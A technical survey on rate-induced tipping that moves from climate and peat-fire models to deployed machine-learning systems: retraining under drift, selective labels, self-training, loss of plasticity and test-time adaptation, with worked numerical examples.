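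Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues derive a formula for the critical rate, which gives about 0.08 °C of air warming a year. In their simulations, the soil follows its equilibrium at 0.075 °C a year. At 0.09 °C, the soil temperature spikes once, then falls and follows the equilibrium again. At 0.3 °C, it spikes twice. The researchers estimate that about 20 years of warming at 0.09 °C a year, less than 2 °C in total, could be enough for the peat to catch fire. The soil recovers in the model, but only after releasing a large amount of its carbon into the atmosphere.

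The boundary here is less definite than a hilltop. Trajectories on both sides return to the same equilibrium, and the size of the excursion grows very steeply across the boundary but without a jump. Mathematicians therefore call it a quasithreshold, and the exact critical rate depends slightly on how large an excursion must be to count as tipping. The proof about threshold instability does not cover such cases. Ashwin and colleagues give an even simpler example of a system that can tip even though every starting state returns to its one equilibrium when the input stays fixed.

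Some excursions last a long time. *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires* (2022) traces zombie fires, which smoulder underground in peat, to a hot state that a soil-carbon model can enter when the climate warms too fast. The state is metastable, meaning long-lived but not permanent.

### Noise turns the critical rate into a probability

All the critical rates so far assume that nothing disturbs the system except the input. Ritchie and Sieber added random noise to the standard model and ran many simulations at each speed and noise level. They raised λ by 6, a change for which the critical speed is ε = 1/6. With noise, some runs escape even below the critical speed, where none would escape without it, and the share that escapes grows as the noise gets stronger. At a noise level of D = 0.2, about 70% of runs escape at the critical speed itself, where a noise-free system would end up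 exactly on the threshold.

Noise of this strength is nearly harmless when the input is constant. It scatters the state by about 0.3 around an equilibrium that is 2 away from the threshold. Kramers' formula, a standard estimate of how often noise pushes a system over a barrier, gives roughly one escape every 2,500 time units, while the middle 80% of a ramp at the critical speed lasts 4.4 time units. Drift makes escape easier because it brings the state and the threshold closer together and lowers the barrier between them. In a steady drift at three quarters of the critical rate, the barrier is an eighth as high as it is when the input is constant. Neither the noise nor the speed would have caused tipping alone, so a critical rate calculated without noise overstates how fast the input can safely change.

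### Recognising a tipping event from data

In real systems, the basins and thresholds are often unknown. Börner and Dijkstra propose a definition of tipping that doesn't require them. They say a system tips when self-amplifying feedback moves it into a lasting new regime and the response is out of proportion to the trigger.

To test for tipping, researchers fit a linear model, in which the system responds in proportion to the input after some delay. The model must match the data before the transition and keep failing afterwards, although it fits again with a new reference state. The new regime must last at least as long as the transition did, and the researchers must identify a feedback that explains the departure. The change doesn't have to be abrupt, and a large lag is not enough by itself, since a linear system can lag too.

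This would change whether some of the earlier examples count as tipping. Börner and Dijkstra classify a temporary departure as an extreme event, so a single compost-bomb spike would probably not qualify as tipping, while a long-lived underground fire might. They also write that the mathematical concept of rate-induced tipping requires several stable states, although their own definition does not. The peat model and the example from Ashwin and colleagues contradict this claim about the mathematical concept.

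The test works only in retrospect, because the new regime has to last for some time before anyone can call it persistent. It also depends on choosing a suitable linear model. For one set of climate runs, a model with oscillations lasting decades misclassified some cases, but one with oscillations lasting centuries classified them all correctly. Börner and Dijkstra leave open how the definition applies to systems that adapt, such as biological and socio-technical ones.

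## Which parts of a deployed AI system can be outrun

The peat, the ocean and the power grid can all fall behind a change because each has a state, such as stored heat or salt, that adjusts slowly. A fixed model's output depends only on the present input, so it has no slow state that could lag behind a fast change.

### Fixed models fail by level

Suppose a bank's fraud filter blocks every payment above 140 euros, and genuine payments are spread evenly between 80 and 120 euros. Prices then rise, moving the whole range up by one euro a month. The filter blocks no genuine payments for the first 20 months, until the top of the range reaches 140 euros. After that, the share of genuine payments it blocks grows by 2.5 percentage points a month, reaching half 40 months after prices began to rise and all of them after 60.

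At an average of 140 the filter blocks half of all genuine payments, whether the rise took 40 days or 40 years, so the speed of the rise only determines when that happens. To the bank, this could still look like a sudden failure under slow drift.

Some fixed models receive inputs that summarise the past, such as a customer's average spending over the last 90 days. The software that computes the average carries a state, so the system can lag behind a change. It still has no tipping threshold, because the average catches up within 90 days after the change ends.

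Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, recorded abrupt failures of fixed models on real data. They tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets from hospitals, airlines, weather records and stock markets. In each simulated deployment, they trained the model on one year of data, froze it and tested it at a random later date. Error grew with the model's age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though the researchers had excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted. One neural network stayed accurate for a year before its error rose sharply, while a ridge regression (a penalised linear model) stayed accurate on the same data.

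Vela and colleagues recommend studying ageing models as dynamic systems, and they describe clusters in the errors as strange attractors, the sets of states toward which a chaotic system tends. This interpretation is hard to accept for models that nobody updated after training, because they have no state that could move toward an attractor. The inputs may have drifted into a region where the network's predictions were bad and the linear model's were still about right. The study didn't vary the speed of the drift, so it cannot support a rate-induced explanation.

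### What a system needs before speed can tip it

The theory in the earlier sections implies three requirements for an AI system:

- a carried state, meaning something from past inputs that affects later behaviour
- a restoring process that moves this state toward the moving equilibrium, with a recovery time
- a tipping threshold produced by feedback, so that beyond some lag the lag itself weakens or reverses the correction

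Many AI systems adjust in steps, for instance at each retraining. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) gives the stepwise form of the theory, which for one state variable is

new displacement = J × old displacement + d

where d comes from the equilibrium's movement during the step. J does the job of the eigenvalue, and the frozen system is stable if J lies between −1 and 1. If J is a constant between 0 and 1 and d is steady, the displacement settles at d/(1 − J). Faster drift then produces a larger lag and nothing worse. For the system to tip, the correction must get weaker as the displacement grows.

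| Part of the system | Carried state | Restoring process, and what sets its recovery time | Feedback that could create a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Weights, updated after each example | Updates on new labels; step size and label delay | None, if labels arrive whatever the model does |
| Scheduled retraining | Weights and stored training data | The next retraining; interval and label delay | Decisions that determine which labels arrive |
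| Self-labelled adaptation | Weights trained on the model's own labels | Updates on labels that are mostly right; step size | Wrong labels make the model worse, which makes more labels wrong |
| Agent with memory | Stored records and rules | New experience displacing old entries; number of tasks | Bad rules lead to bad records, which lead to more bad rules |
| Recommender | Weights and users' tastes | Retraining on recent behaviour; interval and how fast tastes change | Recommendations shift the tastes that the next model learns |
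| Model retrained on its own output | Weights and accumulated text | Fresh human data; time needed to collect it | Poor output becomes training data |
| Human review team | Backlog, skills and checking habits | Clearing the backlog, hiring and training; weeks to years | Overload makes reviewers slower or less careful |

The table is an inference from the theory. Researchers have modelled several of the feedback loops in its last column, but the studies discussed below did not look for a critical rate.

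### Retraining on complete labels

Suppose the bank now retrains its filter every T days. It sets the new cutoff 40 euros above the average genuine payment on the latest day for which it has labels, which arrive d days late. It eventually learns the truth about every payment, including the blocked ones. If the average rises by v euros a day, a new filter starts with a lag of vd, and by the next retraining the lag has grown to

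lag = v(T + d)

With v = 0.5, T = 30 and d = 10, the lag varies between 5 and 20 euros, and the filter never blocks a genuine payment. Doubling v makes the lag vary between 10 and 40 euros, and the filter blocks half of genuine payments just before each retraining. Once prices stop rising, the first retraining at least ten days later removes the whole lag. The failure is not permanent at any speed, because correct labels keep arriving however far behind the filter falls.

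The time needed to train and install a new model adds to the delay. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated this on streams of 10,000 examples. When an update took 520 steps and one was scheduled every 500, the system skipped every other retraining and used only about 10 of its 20 budgeted retrainings. A linear classifier that learned from each example as it arrived was about 77% accurate after the drift, whether the additional full retrainings took 3 steps or 2,050 to go live. Labels arrived immediately in all these runs, so the simulations didn't test the effect of label delay.

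The formula also leaves out label noise, and fresher labels don't always help. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), cutting the label delay from 800 steps to zero improved results on one pooled group of data streams but worsened them on another stream, INSECTS.

A model can also change the data it later learns from, a situation researchers call performative prediction. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine this feedback with outside drift. They assume that a share α of the data comes from a drifting outside source and that the rest responds to the deployed model. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most

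γ = (1 − α)εβ/μ

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how strongly the training gradient responds to a change in the data, and μ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If γ stays below 1 and the stable point moves by at most Δ per round, the lag settles at no more than Δ/(1 − γ), which is 2Δ for γ = 0.5 and 10Δ for γ = 0.9. Strong feedback can make the lag large, but under these assumptions the system does not tip at any drift speed.

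*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that repeated retraining can diverge if any one of the standard assumptions fails. This divergence can happen even when the outside world isn't changing, so it isn't rate-induced. Rate-induced tipping requires retraining that corrects small lags well but large lags badly or not at all.

### When decisions determine the labels

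*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that a model's decisions do not feed back into the model if each case enters the training data regardless of the decision. Lenders and employers rarely meet this condition. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, a problem known as selective labels. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) describes groups that a model repeatedly rejects, so that they never enter its training data even when it is regularly updated.

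*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example of this, using a model with one parameter confined to the range from 0 to B. Every applicant would repay, but 90% have the feature value −1 and 10% have +1. Retraining on labels for all applicants sets the parameter to 0. But if the deployed parameter is above 0, the lender accepts only the +1 group, and retraining on that group alone pushes the parameter to B, as far from the correct value as the range allows. The population never changes, so drift does not cause the error.

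Selective labels could produce a critical rate in the bank's filter once there is drift. Suppose the bank never learns whether a blocked payment was genuine and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that labels for the other payments arrive immediately. Let L be the lag in euros just before a retraining. If L is at most 20, the filter has let every genuine payment through, and retraining removes the whole lag. If L is between 20 and 60, the filter has blocked the largest genuine payments, so the average of those it let through is too low, and a lag of (L − 20)/2 remains after retraining. If L is 60 or more, the filter has blocked every genuine payment, so the bank has no labels to learn from and keeps its old cutoff.

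Now let the average payment rise by 132 euros in total, at two speeds:

- At 22 euros per retraining interval, the rise takes six intervals. The lag before each retraining goes from 22 to 23 and stays below 24, and the filter recovers fully when the rise ends.
- At 44 euros per interval, the rise takes three. The lag goes from 44 to 56 to 62, and the filter blocks every genuine payment from then on, even though prices have stopped rising.

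The critical rate for a long, steady rise is 40 euros per interval. The frozen system still passes the linear stability check at every price level, because a single retraining removes any small error completely (J = 0). The example is invented, and Valdrighi and colleagues do not model drift speed, so it is unknown whether any real filter is close to such a point. The example suggests that the bank could cheaply remove the threshold by letting through a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise block, so that correct labels keep arriving. Where that is too risky, the bank could use the method of Valdrighi and colleagues, which trains on a worst-case estimate of the missing labels and performed almost as well as training on full labels in their lending simulations.

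### Recommenders, generated text and agents

Recommenders have the same kind of loop. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that each new model trains on data that earlier models influenced. Users' tastes are a second state that carries over from one model to the next, and the operator cannot reset them by retraining.

Models that train on generated text depend on human data as their restoring process. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites earlier work in which models repeatedly trained on their own output degenerated, and other work in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilised the training. Speed could matter if generated text spreads faster than developers can collect human text, but that is a conjecture. Feedback is most direct in models that adapt using their own labels. Theorists have proved limits on drift for some learners, and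 experimenters have seen adapting models collapse, but a collapse alone doesn't show that speed caused it.

An agent built on a language model can adapt without changing its weights by storing experience from past tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe in *More Memory, Worse Agents* how errors can recur in such a memory. A faulty rule leads to faulty actions, the agent stores a record of them, and it later infers the same rule from that record, even if someone has deleted the original. On a benchmark of household tasks, an agent using the memory method ExpeL with Llama-4-Scout succeeded 7.2% of the time, compared with 29.3% for an agent without memory. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, ExpeL raised the success rate from 70.4% to 88.0%. Memory therefore does not always amplify errors, and its effect depends heavily on the underlying model.

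The restoring process in agents can also be weak. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), which changes an environment while an agent works in it, agents gave identical assessments before and after the change in 36.3% of eligible episodes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) added noise to a driving agent's initial memory, and performance dropped rapidly within 500 executions. This happened even when the memory was held fixed, so the drop shows that bad records do harm but not that they multiply through feedback. None of these experiments varied how fast the environment changed.

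### The people who check the output

A review team carries over a backlog, and its members' skills and habits also persist. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) compares the team's load (the number of items times the time each needs) with its capacity. If load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, load always overtakes capacity eventually. At 30% growth a year and constant capacity, doubling the staff at the start delays that point by only 2.6 years.

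Much of this is still a level effect, because a team whose load exceeds its capacity falls behind even if the load stays constant. The speed of the increase matters when the team could hire enough people given time. In one of Naito's examples, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. An office could prepare for that increase over several years but hardly in a month. For the surge to cause lasting failure, overload would also have to reduce capacity. Naito mentions that fatigue may do this but leaves it out of the growth formula. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a plausible way this could happen, in which repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex and eventually lose the skills to check at all.

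The best direct evidence on a threshold in how people check AI is mixed. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people who could check an AI's answers or accept them unchecked. As colleagues who visibly skipped checking became more influential, the share of decisions people checked fell from 29% to 0.2%. A simplified equation for this process has two stable states with a threshold between them when people respond strongly enough to their colleagues. In the full simulation, however, groups that started with high trust and low trust ended up in the same state at every strength of influence. Chance, changing beliefs and differences between people had smoothed out the threshold. The AI's quality stayed constant, so the simulation could not test whether the speed of a change in quality matters.

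### Running the same change at several speeds

An operator can test directly for rate-induced tipping by starting copies of a system in the same state and putting them through the same sequence of conditions at different speeds. The operator must then hold the final conditions for several recovery times, so that any ordinary lag can disappear.

If the error depends only on the conditions reached, the failure is a level effect. If faster runs have larger errors that fade after the change stops, the system lags without tipping. If slow runs recover but faster ones stay failed under the same final conditions, rate-induced tipping is the likely explanation. Repeating the runs at each speed with different random seeds helps separate these effects from noise. Testing only two speeds may not be enough, since a system can tip at one speed and survive a faster one, as the power-grid model did.

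The retraining interval, the label delay and the number of examples per day should stay the same in all runs. Otherwise, the test speeds up the system along with its surroundings. Dropping examples to shorten a recorded stream is risky because it changes how much data each retraining receives.

Dasari's experiment comes fairly close to this test. It replaced one labelling rule with another, either at once or over 1,000 steps. Models frozen between scheduled retrainings averaged 70.3% accuracy after the abrupt change and 71.2% after the gradual one, so there was no sign of tipping. When a drift detector triggered retraining, accuracy was lower after the gradual change (55.2%) than after the abrupt one (61.4%), because the detector often missed the gradual change. A difference between speeds can therefore arise because the detector missed the drift, not because the drift outran the system.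 The accuracies are averaged over the whole period after the drift began, so they don't show which models had recovered by the end.

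## Critical drift rates in learning systems

Mathematicians can calculate how drift speed affects some simple learners without testing the same change at several speeds. Most of these learners only lag further behind as the drift speeds up, but a few have a critical rate.

### A learner with one optimum

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly moves a model's weights a small way down the slope of the loss, a measure of the model's errors. Take a single weight x with the loss ½h(x − x*)², where x* is the best value and h is the curvature. The slope is h(x − x*), so a step of size η removes a fraction ηh of the distance to x*. If the optimum moves by v during each step, the stepwise equation from the previous section applies with J = 1 − ηh and d = v, and the lag settles at

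lag = v/(ηh)

The learner recovers in about 1/(ηh) steps, and its lag behind the optimum is the optimum's speed multiplied by this recovery time. With η = 0.1 and h = 0.5, recovery takes 20 steps, so an optimum that moves 0.01 per step stays 0.2 ahead. The pull toward the optimum grows in proportion to the lag, so this learner has no critical rate.

A small change to the loss creates a critical drift rate. Some robust losses give less weight to extreme errors, so their slope shrinks at large distances from the optimum. Suppose the slope at lag e is h·e·exp(−e²/2). The slope is greatest at e = 1, where it is about 0.61h, so the learner cannot move faster than 0.61ηh per step. If the optimum moves faster than that, the lag grows past 1 and the slope decreases, as in the standard model. The learner would still return after the drift stopped, because there is only one optimum, but from a lag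 of 5 the return would take more than 10,000 recovery times.

Real training also has noise, because each step uses only a few examples. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, bound the expected squared distance to the optimum, up to a constant factor, by

(1 − μη)^t × (initial squared distance) + ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))²

Here μ is the smallest curvature, σ² the variance of the noise and Δ the distance the optimum moves per step. The last term is the square of the lag v/(ηh). A larger step size reduces the lag but increases the noise term. With μ and σ both 1, the best step size for Δ = 0.01 is about 0.06, and the noise and lag terms add up to 0.09. For Δ = 0.1 the best step size is 0.27 and the sum is 0.41. Making the drift ten times faster therefore increases the squared error less than fivefold.

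*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) confirms this smooth pattern, measuring drift by summing the squares of the target's movements. By this measure, a displacement of 10 counts as 100 in one jump but only as 1 when spread evenly over 100 steps. Khodadadian also proves that, over a certain range of drift, no method, even one that can see future observations, can beat a well-chosen constant step size by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

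Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that averages past gradients, can make tracking worse. In *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026) tracked a drifting optimum in 100 dimensions for 5,000 steps. In one setting, the squared error was 1.3 without momentum and 12.3 with a standard amount. They attribute the difference to lag from outdated gradients, but the error with momentum rose almost in proportion to the noise variance, so most of it was probably amplified noise. In another setting, with small steps, weak momentum and little noise, momentum cut the error from 1.04 to 0.34.

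All these proofs assume that the pull toward the optimum grows at least in proportion to the distance, which rules out a threshold. Yet some learners without that guarantee also degrade smoothly. In the 1990s, Vicente, Kinouchi and Caticha studied a perceptron, a classifier with a single layer of weights, learning a rule that drifts at random (*Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning of Drifting Concepts*). For slow drift of strength D, its long-run error is about 0.45 D^(1/3) with the best algorithm and 0.42 D^(1/4) with a cruder one. Even if the rule always moves directly away from the learner, the error follows a power of D.

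A network can also fail almost completely under fast drift without tipping. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while repeatedly swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits. With a swap every 100 images and a constant step size, accuracy fell almost to chance. In other runs they alternated between fast and slow swapping, and accuracy returned to normal whenever the swapping slowed. The network had lagged far behind the changing labels but had not crossed a threshold. A version that adjusted its own step size kept improving even at the fastest rate.

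### A two-unit network that stops specialising

In *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift*, Straat, Abadi and colleagues (2020) found a learner that has a critical drift rate. They used a standard setup from statistical physics in which a teacher network defines the correct answers and a student network learns from examples labeled with them. Both networks have two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the N inputs by its own weights, sums the results and applies a fixed function g. The network's output is the sum of its two units' outputs.

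To predict well, each student unit has to match a different teacher unit. Straat and colleagues call this specialization and measure it by

S = |R₁ − R₂|

where R₁ and R₂ are the overlaps (dot products) between one student unit's weights and those of the two teacher units. At the start of training, neither student unit is closer to one teacher unit than to the other, so both learn the same mixture of the two. The error falls quickly and then stays nearly constant for a long time, which is the plateau. Small differences between the student units grow during the plateau, and eventually each unit specialises and the error falls again.

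The drift moves the teacher. With every example, its two weight vectors turn slightly in random directions, while they keep their length and stay at right angles to each other. What the student has learned therefore becomes outdated, and its overlaps shrink:

dR/dα = (change from learning) − δR

Here α is the number of examples divided by N, and δ is the strength of the drift. For small step sizes η, the learning term is proportional to η, so the outcome depends on the ratio δ/η. (The paper prints the ratio as a product, ηδ, but its equations require division.) As in the formula v/(ηh), a student with twice the step size can tolerate twice the drift.

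During the plateau, the specialization S grows like e^(λt), where the eigenvalue λ depends on the drift. λ is positive without drift, but Straat and colleagues found that it falls linearly as δ/η increases and reaches zero at a critical value. Beyond that value λ is negative, so small differences between the units shrink and the student stays on the plateau for as long as the drift continues, where it follows only a rough average of the teacher.

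| | Sigmoidal units (S-shaped g) | Rectified linear units (g is zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical drift, δ/η | about 0.0615 | about 0.225 |
| Examples until the teacher's overlap with its old self halves, at the critical drift | about 113,000 | about 31,000 |
| Effect of small weight decay on the plateau | lengthens it | shortens it |
| Weight decay that prevents specialization | about 0.0255, at a drift of 0.03 | about 1.125, at a drift of 0.2 |

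The second row follows from the equations with N = 500 and η = 0.05, the values used in the simulations. Even a teacher that takes more than 100,000 examples to turn that far is drifting too fast for the sigmoidal student.

The plateau gets much longer near the critical drift. If specialization starts at S₀ and must reach S₁ before the error visibly improves, the plateau lasts about ln(S₁/S₀)/λ. Since λ falls linearly to zero at the critical drift, the plateau is about twice as long at half the critical drift as it is without drift, about ten times as long at 90% and about a hundred times as long at 99%. Someone watching the error could not easily distinguish a student that needs more time from one that will never specialize. Under this formula, larger networks also have longer plateaus because their random starting weights give a smaller S₀, but the increase is only logarithmic.

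Straat and colleagues checked the theory against ten simulated training runs for each drift strength. The errors on the plateau and at the end of training closely matched the theory. The length of the plateau matched less well, because it depends on random fluctuations that the theory leaves out.

Specialization doesn't always reduce the error. With sigmoidal units and a drift between 0.036 and 0.061, the student leaves the plateau and ends up with a higher error than it had there, because its weights grow too large. A suitable amount of weight decay prevents this. Weight decay shrinks all the student's weights slightly at each step, so older examples count for less. A small amount of it lowers the final error with both kinds of unit.

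Too much weight decay has the same effect as too much drift. With weight decay of strength γ, the last term in the equation for R becomes −(δ + γ)R, so the student's overlaps fade as they would if the teacher moved faster. For sigmoidal units the two effects are almost interchangeable. At a drift of 0.03, specialization becomes impossible at a weight decay of 0.0255, and the sum of the two, 0.0555, is close to the critical drift of 0.0615. Rectified linear units tolerate far more weight decay. Straat and colleagues suggest this is because they can specialize using fewer recent examples.

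### How close this comes to rate-induced tipping

If the teacher stops at any position, the student can specialise and stay specialised, and no position is more dangerous than another. Only the teacher's movement prevents specialisation, which fits the definition of rate-induced tipping. Because the overlaps are measured relative to the moving teacher, the critical drift is a bifurcation in the drift rate, like the one in the standard model when it is written in its moving coordinate.

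The failure is less sudden than in the standard model, however. Straat and colleagues' eigenvalue describes a student that has not yet specialised, so it shows that fast drift prevents learning. It does not directly show that a trained student would lose what it has learned, but their results for the end of training suggest that it would. The student can maintain less specialisation as the drift approaches the critical value, and none at that value. If the drift slowly sped up, performance would probably decline without a sudden drop.

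The failure is also reversible. When the teacher stops drifting, λ becomes positive again and the student leaves the plateau. In the frozen system, the unspecialised state lies on the boundary between two equally good solutions, because it does not matter which student unit matches which teacher unit. Fast drift holds the student at this boundary, but the student reaches a correct solution whichever side it falls to afterwards. The harm would last only if one side led to a bad solution that the learner could not leave.

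The model is also very small, with random inputs and labels that are always correct. Straat and colleagues expect their main results to hold for networks with more hidden units, though with more complicated behaviour.

### How much drift learning theory allows

The two-unit calculation applies to one network and one training method. Since the early 1990s, learning theorists have asked more generally how fast the correct rule can change before no method can guarantee a given error. They measure drift by Δ, the probability that a random example's correct label changes from one round to the next. They measure the complexity of the possible rules by the VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way.

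*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) summarises the early results. David Helmbold and Philip Long showed that a learner can keep its error below ε if Δ is at most about ε²/(d log(1/ε)), and Long later removed the logarithm. Helmbold and Long also proved that, for rules made up of n intervals on a line, no learner can guarantee an error below ε if Δ may be as large as e⁴ε²/n. With ten intervals and a target error of 5%, the guarantee is impossible if 1.4% of the correct labels may change with every new example.

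The early methods needed to know the drift rate in advance. Hanneke and colleagues removed this requirement. Their learner looks back over the longest stretch of recent examples that some rule can still fit with few mistakes, and it predicts using such a rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error at time T is at most a constant times the smallest value, over all window lengths m, of

(1/m) Σᵢ Σⱼ Δⱼ + [d log(m/d) + log(1/δ)]/m

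In the first sum, i runs over the last m examples. In the second, j runs over the rounds since example i. The first term is therefore the average amount by which the rule may have changed since the examples in the window arrived, and it grows with the length of the window. The second term is the error from having only m examples to learn from, and it shrinks as the window gets longer. (Here δ is a probability of failure, unlike the drift strength in the two-unit model.)

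When the drift rate is constant, the first term is Δ(m + 1)/2. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, if one label in a million changes per round, the best window is about 11,000 examples long and the expression is 0.012. If drift is a hundred times faster, so that one label in ten thousand changes per round, the best window shrinks to about 870 examples and the expression grows about eightfold, to 0.098. The constant in the proof is at least several hundred, so the theorem does not guarantee an error of 1.2%, or even a useful one, at these drift rates. It shows how the error scales with drift, roughly as √(dΔ).

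These limits are not critical rates in the sense of tipping. The tolerable drift depends on how much error the user will accept, and slightly faster drift requires accepting only slightly more error. These learners can also recover from any lag, as the bank's filter can when it gets complete labels.

### Models that label their own data

A model without new labels can train on its own predictions, a method called self-training. This can create a true critical rate, because a model that falls too far behind the drift generates wrong labels and then trains on them.

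Suppose a model sorts items into two classes using one number. Class A is spread evenly from −3 to −1 and class B from 1 to 3, and the model's boundary is at 0. Both classes move to the right in steps, by 4 in total. After each step, the model labels the new items using its old boundary. It then places a new boundary halfway between the highest item it labelled A and the lowest item it labelled B.

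- In five moves of 0.8, no item crosses the old boundary before the model updates it. The boundary follows all the way to 4, and the model makes no mistakes.
- In three moves of 1.33, the first move carries some class A items past 0, and the model labels them B. The gap between its two groups closes at 0, so the boundary stays where it is. After the third move all of class A lies above 0, and the model labels every item B.

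The critical rate is 1 per round, equal to the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest item. After the faster change, the model stays wrong even if nothing moves again, because retraining on its own labels reproduces the same boundary. In the frozen system, a displacement of less than 1 disappears in one round. The example is invented, but it meets every requirement for rate-induced tipping, including a permanent failure that depends only on the speed of the change. Labelling and retraining twice as often would double the speed that the model can follow.

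Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a related condition for linear classifiers with many inputs. Let ρ be the largest distance that any part of a class has to move between consecutive rounds, and let R be the maximum size of the classifier's weights, so that 1/R acts as the margin. Their guarantee requires that ρ < 1/R, that class proportions stay the same, and that a good classifier exists at every stage. The classifier's loss then grows by a factor of at most 2/(1 − ρR) per round, plus smaller terms.

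They also showed that self-training needs regularization, a penalty that favours simple models, even with unlimited data. In the invented example, the old boundary already fits the model's own labels perfectly, so training only to fit those labels would never move it. Choosing the middle of the gap is a form of regularization, and it lets the boundary follow the data.

Kumar and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by at most 5 degrees and tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The network recognised about 32% of them without adaptation and 33% after training itself directly on the rotated digits. When it trained itself on unlabelled digits whose rotation increased in small steps, it reached 88%. Training on the same unlabelled digits all at once gave only 38%, so the improvement came mainly from the order of the images. On yearbook portraits taken over several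 decades, the step-by-step method reached 84%, compared with 77% for a single step. These experiments show that step size matters, but they compare only one large step with many small ones, so they do not locate a critical rate.

The original guarantee quickly becomes useless. If each shift is half the margin, the loss may grow fourfold per round and about a millionfold over ten rounds. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced this exponential growth with a bound of the form

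final error ≤ initial error + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

for T rounds with n examples each, where Δ is now the average distance between the data in successive rounds. The O and Õ hide constants and, in the second case, logarithms as well. The term T/√n grows with the number of rounds, so splitting the change into ever smaller steps does not help indefinitely if each step has only n examples. The new bound has no critical step size, however. If the data move in a straight line, TΔ is the same for one large step as for many small ones. The bound therefore cannot explain why a single large step fails. The older condition ρ < 1/R comes closer to explaining it.

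Correct labels remove this limit. *Ultrafast On-Chip Online Learning via Spline Locality in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) describes a test in which each new image of a digit was rotated 0.005 degrees further than the last, reaching nearly 230 degrees in total. A model that updated on every labelled image was far more accurate than one that stopped updating before the rotation began.

### When the ability to follow decays

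The analysis so far assumes that the learner's own properties, such as its step size, stay constant. However, deep networks that train on changing data for a long time can gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) lists several signs, including hidden units that no longer respond to inputs, weights that keep growing and internal representations that use fewer and fewer independent features. Linear networks do not lose plasticity, so the formulas for learners with a single optimum do not account for it.

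One explanation is that the effective step size shrinks. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links loss of plasticity to growing weights, which make each update smaller relative to the weights. By the formula v/(ηh), halving the effective step size doubles the lag at the same drift rate. In the two-unit network, it would also halve the drift rate that the student can tolerate. After long use, a learner's critical rate could therefore fall below a drift rate it once tolerated comfortably. This is an inference from the formulas, but it suggests raising the step size again as a remedy. The grokking paper reports that doing so can restore much of the network's ability to learn new features.

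*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta et al., 2025) describes a more abrupt mechanism. It defines loss of plasticity as training becoming trapped in a region of weight space that gradient descent cannot leave. One kind of trap consists of saturated units, whose output hardly changes and which therefore receive almost no corrections. Another consists of cloned units, which have become copies of each other and receive identical corrections. On its plateau, the sigmoidal two-unit network is close to the second kind of trap because its two student units are nearly identical. Without drift, small differences between the units grow and free the student, but above the critical drift rate these differences shrink and the student moves deeper into the trap.

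It is less clear whether the speed of change causes traps like these in deep networks. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that most research on plasticity switches abruptly between tasks, which real environments rarely do. It hypothesizes that gradual change preserves plasticity, and proposes testing this by blending the inputs and labels of successive tasks. Such a test has to separate two opposing effects. Slower change makes each new task easier to follow, but if examples arrive at a constant rate, it also means more training steps, which gives the weights more time to grow. A network could therefore survive a fast change but fail when the same change happens slowly.

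## Sudden failures in adapting models and agents, and whether speed caused them

Image classifiers that keep training after deployment can lose almost all their accuracy while conditions change smoothly. Rate-induced tipping could explain this, but so could the accumulated effects of the model's own updates, which can ruin it even if conditions change slowly or not at all. Experiments at several drift speeds help to separate the two explanations. Researchers have found similar failures in language models and agents, and some call them tipping, but their experiments vary how much experience a system accumulates, not how fast its surroundings change.

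### Training on confidence instead of labels

In test-time adaptation, a model continues to adjust itself on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. For example, a classifier that learned from clear photographs might adapt to fog while the camera is running. Nobody labels the foggy images, so the model needs a training signal that it can compute from its own predictions. The usual choice is the entropy of a prediction,

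H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model assigns to class c. Entropy measures uncertainty. With two classes, a prediction of 50% and 50% has an entropy of 0.69, a prediction of 90% and 10% has 0.33, and a certain prediction has 0.

Tent, the method on which many later ones build, repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a batch of images (64 in the experiments below) and rescales its internal signals using their mean and variance in that batch.
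2. It calculates class probabilities for each image.
3. It calculates the average entropy of these predictions.
4. It changes a small set of weights, which stretch and shift the rescaled signals, in the direction that lowers the entropy. It then uses the new weights for the next batch.

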